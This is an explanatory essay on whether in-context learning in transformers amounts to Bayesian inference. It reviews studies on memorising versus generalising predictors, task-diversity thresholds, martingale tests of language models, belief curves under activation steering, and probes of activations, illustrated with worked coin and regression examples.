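Suppose engineers draw ten coins from the Beta(2,2) mint and train a network on long sequences of flips from only those ten. The network might then assume that the next coin is one of the ten, or that it is a new coin from a mint that can make coins of any bias. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call a predictor that makes the first assumption memorising and one that makes the second generalising. Both apply Bayes' rule to the context, but with different priors. Transformers move between the two, depending on how many tasks they trained on and for how long.

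### Two ways to read the same examples

The difference is easiest to see in regression, where the task is to estimate how an output depends on an input. Suppose each output is a slope times the input, plus noise with variance 0.25, and the training tasks had only two slopes, −1 and 0.5. The memorising predictor gives each of these slopes a prior probability of one half and rules out all others. The generalising predictor assumes that slopes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its best estimate is

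estimated slope = sum of (input × output) / (sum of input² + 0.25)

Statisticians call this ridge regression. The 0.25 pulls the estimate towards zero, and matters less as examples accumulate.

Now the context contains examples of a new task with a slope of 1.5. For simplicity, every input is 1 and every output is exactly 1.5.

| Examples in context | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
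|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.46 |

More examples only increase the probability that the memorising predictor assigns to the wrong slope. But it does better on tasks it has memorised. If the slope is 0.5, a single example brings its estimate to 0.48, while the generalising predictor's estimate reaches only 0.40.

An experiment by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this contrast important. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they trained transformers on regression problems with eight inputs, so each task was a list of eight slopes. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a bell curve for each run and varied the number of tasks between runs. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples of one task, and a standard run used about 128 million sequences. They then compared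 the network's predictions with those of the two ideal predictors.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the network more like the memorising predictor. Above it, the extra sequences made the network more like ridge regression, even though they gave it more chances to learn the list of tasks.

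The researchers built a memorising predictor that smeared each known task over its neighbours, using the amount of smearing that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, which suggests that it had not simply memorised a blurred version of the list. The threshold also rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000 as the number of inputs went from 8 to 32, even though the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

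Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because the ideal predictor for the training tasks is the memorising one, and the network did worse. This is evidence against the claim that the network infers which training task produced its context. It is still compatible with inference from a broader prior, since ridge regression is what Bayes' rule prescribes for tasks drawn from the bell curve. The result also supports the view that the network learns from its context, because it used that context to fit a task that no training sequence had contained.

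### Why a network would generalise at all

A network above the threshold accepts a higher training loss than it needs to, which is odd for a system trained to reduce that loss. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by treating training as a choice between the two predictors, in which simpler predictors start with a higher prior probability. The memorising predictor has to store its list of tasks, so it becomes more complex as the list grows. To put a number on this, they compressed the code and data for each predictor and took the size of the smallest file. Their equation has the form

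log odds of memorising = evidence from training − penalty for extra complexity

The evidence depends on how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, multiplied by the number of training steps raised to a power below 1.

For example, suppose the evidence is 0.05 times the square root of the number of steps, and the penalty is 10. After 10,000 steps the evidence is 5, and the memorising predictor has a probability of less than 1%. The probability reaches 50% after 40,000 steps and more than 99% after 90,000. If a longer list of tasks doubled the penalty, the probability would reach 50% only after 160,000 steps. A longer list also brings the two predictors' losses closer together, which delays the change further.

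In this model, the network's forecast is an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on regression, classification and forecasting draws from urns holding several types of ball. They fitted only three numbers for a whole set of training runs. Across many network and task settings, the model accounted on average for 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions, and did about as well for the urns.

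The equation also explains why some networks generalise early in training and later stop. The penalty dominates at first, and then the evidence overtakes it. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks. This conflicts with the 2023 experiment, in which Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, longer training only brought a network closer to the generalising predictor. The threshold may therefore partly reflect how long researchers are willing to train, although the model allows the switch to memorising to take infinitely long when the two predictors' forecasts are nearly the same.

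The fit is impressive, but the researchers chose settings in which two predictors account for most of what a network does, and they modelled its forecasts for training tasks, not new ones. Their account of training isn't strictly Bayesian. If the gap in loss stays the same, an exact Bayesian's log odds grow in proportion to the amount of data. In their account, the log odds grow more slowly, in line with how losses usually fall during training.

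Wurgaft and colleagues say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. A generalising network departs from Bayes' rule if we take the list of training tasks as the prior, while a memorising network departs from it if we take the distribution that produced the list. Someone who had tossed ten coins from a mint, and had no reason to think they were the only ones, would be sensible to expect an eleventh to have a different bias. The departure that Raventós and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence against inference and no evidence against learning.

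The number of tasks matters outside regression too. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) gave a transformer triples of numbers x, y and z, where z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number. If a is 2, b is 3 and the divisor is 7, then x = 4 and y = 5 give z = 2. The network never saw a or b, so it had to infer the rule from the triples. It reached high accuracy on new rules only when it had trained on at least 256 others. With that much training, its accuracy on new rules rose steadily as the context grew from 1 example to 32, as we would expect if it used the examples to work out the rule.

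### Identifying a task and fitting it

In an earlier theoretical paper, *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua (2023) studied networks trained on a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that a few examples can be enough for such a network to perform one of those tasks, and concluded that, in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. We should expect this when the new task is in the mixture, because once the network has identified the task, it has little left to learn.

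Since then, the experiments on task diversity have shown that networks can fit tasks they were not trained on. Theory has also distinguished more carefully between identifying a task and fitting it. Wakayama and Suzuki, who divided a network's error into a Bayes gap and a posterior variance, consider mixtures of families of tasks. One family might contain every straight line and another a range of curves. The network then has to infer both the family and the function within it from the context.

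Suppose each example is on average three times as probable under the right family as under the wrong one. Ten examples then give odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favour of the right family. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the probability of the wrong families shrinks exponentially in this way. Fitting within the right family is much slower. If that family is the straight lines through the origin, with the same bell curve, noise and inputs as in the example above, the posterior variance of the slope is 0.048 after five examples, 0.024 after ten and 0.012 after twenty. Each halving takes twice as many examples as the last. Short contexts therefore mainly test identification, while long ones mainly test learning within a family.

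They also trained an ordinary transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear tasks. Its error stayed close to that of the ideal predictor, and after a few examples it approached the error of a predictor given the task's family in advance.

The proof about identification concerns the ideal predictor, so it applies to a network only to the extent that the network's Bayes gap is small. The bound on that gap covers only a simplified transformer, and it assumes that training finds the best weights available and that a small change to one example changes the ideal forecast only slightly. The new tasks must also come from the same mixture as the training tasks, so the theory can't explain why a network trained on a finite list of tasks also fits tasks outside it. The theory does undermine the choice between identifying and learning, because Bayes' rule can use one posterior both to identify the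 family, which looks like recognition, and to estimate the slope, which looks like learning.

### Letting a network continue its own sequence

Researchers usually test whether a network is Bayesian by comparing its next forecast with the ideal one. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that two observers can agree on a forecast while holding different beliefs. Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by an unknown number, and the output is 1 when both inputs are 1. One observer expects both numbers to be moderate, and concludes that each is probably around 0.5. Another expects most such numbers to be zero, and concludes that one is probably about 1 and the other about 0. If the next inputs are 1 and −1, both observers' average forecast is 0, but the first thinks 0 is the most likely output, while the second expects an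 output near 1 or −1.

Their method applies to what they call Bayes-filtered transformers, which are trained on sequences generated by first drawing a hidden task at random, as in the coin example. To estimate the network's posterior over the task, they use its forecasts to continue the sequence. The network forecasts the next toss, and a program picks heads or tails with the forecast probabilities and adds the result to the context before the next forecast. After many tosses, they record the proportion of heads in the whole sequence, then start again from the original context. The distribution of these proportions over many runs approximates the posterior, or the prior if the runs start from an empty context.

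They tried this on a transformer trained on coins with every bias equally likely. Its runs from a context equivalent to 5 heads and 27 tails closely followed Beta(6,28), the correct posterior, which has a mean of 0.176. Runs from an empty context closely followed the prior.

Aswadi and colleagues describe this as recovering the beliefs a network has internalised. The method gives more information than a single forecast does, because it shows what the network's forecasts imply about long sequences. But the urn that gains a matching ball after every draw would pass the same test if it started with 6 heads balls and 28 tails balls, so passing doesn't show that the network represents a fixed bias.

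In three kinds of task, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorising predictor to the generalising one as the number of training tasks grew. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they first approached the generalising predictor during training, then moved towards the memorising one. The earlier findings therefore hold for whole posteriors as well as forecasts. In one case, a regression network trained on eight tasks received a context from a new task, and its recovered posterior matched neither predictor. The network may really have departed from both, or the method may have failed. The method works only if a network's own samples don't distort its later forecasts, and Aswadi and colleagues couldn't verify that condition.

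### When a network's own samples move its forecasts

After eight heads in ten tosses, an observer with a Beta(2,2) prior puts the chance of heads at 0.714. Suppose the observer imagines the next toss, drawing it from that forecast. An imaginary head would raise the forecast to 11/15, and an imaginary tail would lower it to 10/15. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is

10/14 × 11/15 + 4/14 × 10/15 = 0.714

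The forecast hasn't changed on average, which makes sense because the observer has no new evidence. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. A forecaster who moved to 0.8 after an imaginary head and 0.6 after an imaginary tail would average 0.743, and would have become more confident in heads without seeing another toss.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses this property to make the best-known case against the Bayesian account of language models. The paper illustrates why the property matters with a drug company that has results for 50 of its 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's own samples shift its forecasts, the company could get a different forecast for the same patient depending on which patient's result is filled in first.

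The researchers tested several language models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on three kinds of data. In the coin experiment, the context held 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each model then generated continuations of 25 or 100 flips, and the researchers checked whether the results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian observer. With 25 flips, most models mostly stayed within that range, though GPT-4 was an exception for two of the three coins. With 100 flips, results fell outside it more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, most models clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test in which the context described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

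Falck and colleagues acknowledge that small errors can build up over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 steps and 63% within 100. They therefore put more weight on the failures in short continuations, which occurred mainly in the experiments with numbers and words.

Passing the test wouldn't have shown that a model was Bayesian. The forecaster that always moves halfway towards the latest result has the martingale property too. From 0.714 it goes to 0.857 after a head and 0.357 after a tail, which average 0.714 when weighted by their probabilities. But its forecasts depend on the order of the tosses, and its uncertainty never shrinks. If it continues its own sequence, it always ends in an unbroken run of heads or of tails, however many real tosses it has seen. Falck and colleagues' third check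 would detect the lack of shrinking uncertainty, because it measures whether the spread of a model's continuations narrows as the context grows. For a fair coin, the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came close to the Bayesian rate of narrowing. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 narrowed more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few flips.

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian, but the models' failures count only against Bayesian inference about a coin with one fixed bias. The test compares the forecast for the next flip with the forecast for a much later one, and these must agree only if the observer assumes that all the flips come from one unchanging coin. Someone who suspects that the coin is wearing down in a way that favours heads will expect more heads later on, and can reach both forecasts by Bayes' rule.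 A language model may not assume an unchanging coin either, because it has learned from text, where order nearly always matters.

They count even less against learning. An observer who estimates a coin's bias but ignores every tenth toss isn't an ideal Bayesian about a single coin, because moving a head into tenth place would change the forecast. The estimate still approaches the true bias, and it would be strange to deny that the observer is learning it.

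### Belief curves in language models

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether they would make various statements. The context contained up to 128 answers typical of a particular character, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The character would answer yes to half of the statements and no to the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. As the number of answers in the context grew, the models' own answers changed little at first, then quickly, then levelled off.

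Bigelow and colleagues explain the curve as a change in the probability that the character applies:

log odds of the character = starting log odds + c × (number of examples)^(1 − α)

Suppose the starting log odds are −4 (a probability of 1.8%), c is 0.8 and α is 0.5. Then 4 examples raise the probability to 8%, 25 raise it to 50%, and 100 raise it to 98%.

The same equation covers activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations. Bigelow and colleagues computed the list by taking the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. In their account, steering adds a constant to the log odds, just as a change in the prior would. If steering added 2 in the example above, the model would reach 50% after about six examples instead of 25. The researchers fitted the equation to Llama-3.1-8B's answers at some steering strengths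 and used it to predict the answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five characters.

An S-shaped curve with adjustable parameters can fit many processes, so the smooth rise alone isn't strong evidence of Bayesian updating. The additive effect of steering and examples on the log odds is harder to explain as a coincidence. But the equation also departs from the simplest form of Bayes' rule. If the examples are independent and equally informative, each should raise the log odds by the same amount. In the case above, the first raises them by 0.8 and the hundredth by only 0.04. A Bayesian might discount later examples because they repeat what earlier ones showed, but Bigelow and colleagues include the discount because it fits the data. They also note that their equation describes average behaviour better than individual answers.

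These curves support the view that a context selects something the model learned in training. The training text included many characters, and the examples made one of them more probable. Bigelow and colleagues found similar curves in a test that looks more like learning something new, in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial sentences had swapped meanings. But there are only six ways to assign three labels to three meanings, so a model could still succeed by choosing among them. The discount for later examples makes the updating less than ideal as inference, but it doesn't count against learning, since people also pay less attention to the hundredth example than to the first.

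### Beliefs in activations

The studies so far examine only the forecasts a network produces from its context. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues examined what happens inside the network. According to Aswadi and colleagues, Shai's team trained transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes from step to step and influences what appears. The rain sensor example fits this model if each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. An ideal observer would revise the probability of rain after each reading, and again overnight because the weather might have changed.

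Shai and colleagues trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, to reproduce the correct posterior probabilities from the network's residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its output. The probe succeeded. This result fits the description of the network as inferring states, because the hidden quantity changes from one observation to the next and the network holds its posterior in activity, where Friston and Parr think the brain holds its estimates of states.

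However, the location alone doesn't settle much. In a network that forecasts coin tosses, the activations carry the counts of heads and tails, which determine the posterior over a parameter. Probes are also limited, because researchers need to know the correct posterior before they can train one, and a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

Steering changes a model's activations, so it can show whether they affect the answers, which a probe can't. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, which suggests that those layers hold something like the model's degree of belief in a character. But it had no clear effect in some models, and the effects of very strong steering no longer followed the equation. We would also see a constant push towards certain answers if steering strengthened a habit of responding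 without changing any estimate of how probable the character was.

### Learning without Bayes' rule

All of these studies use Bayes' rule as the standard. Adrian de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, uses a standard from computational learning theory instead. Roughly, a system learns a task if, given enough examples, it will probably make few errors on new cases. This definition doesn't require a prior or a posterior, and it allows forecasts that depend on the order of the examples, as long as errors become rare.

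De Wynter argues that in-context learning qualifies as learning in this mathematical sense, but that only experiments can show how much a model learns. In a large set of tests, he found that language models did learn from examples but had a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. They tended to rely on regularities in the prompt, and their accuracy could fall when new cases came from a different distribution than the examples. Accuracy also varied widely between formally similar tasks.

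Failures like these count against learning in a way that violations of the martingale property don't. A model that has picked up an accidental regularity in its examples may update on them coherently and still get new cases wrong. Similarly, the memorising predictor in the regression example applies Bayes' rule perfectly to its two slopes, but when the true slope is 1.5, its estimate stays at 0.5 however many examples it receives. By de Wynter's standard, it can learn the two tasks on its list but not the third, although its inference is equally good in all three.
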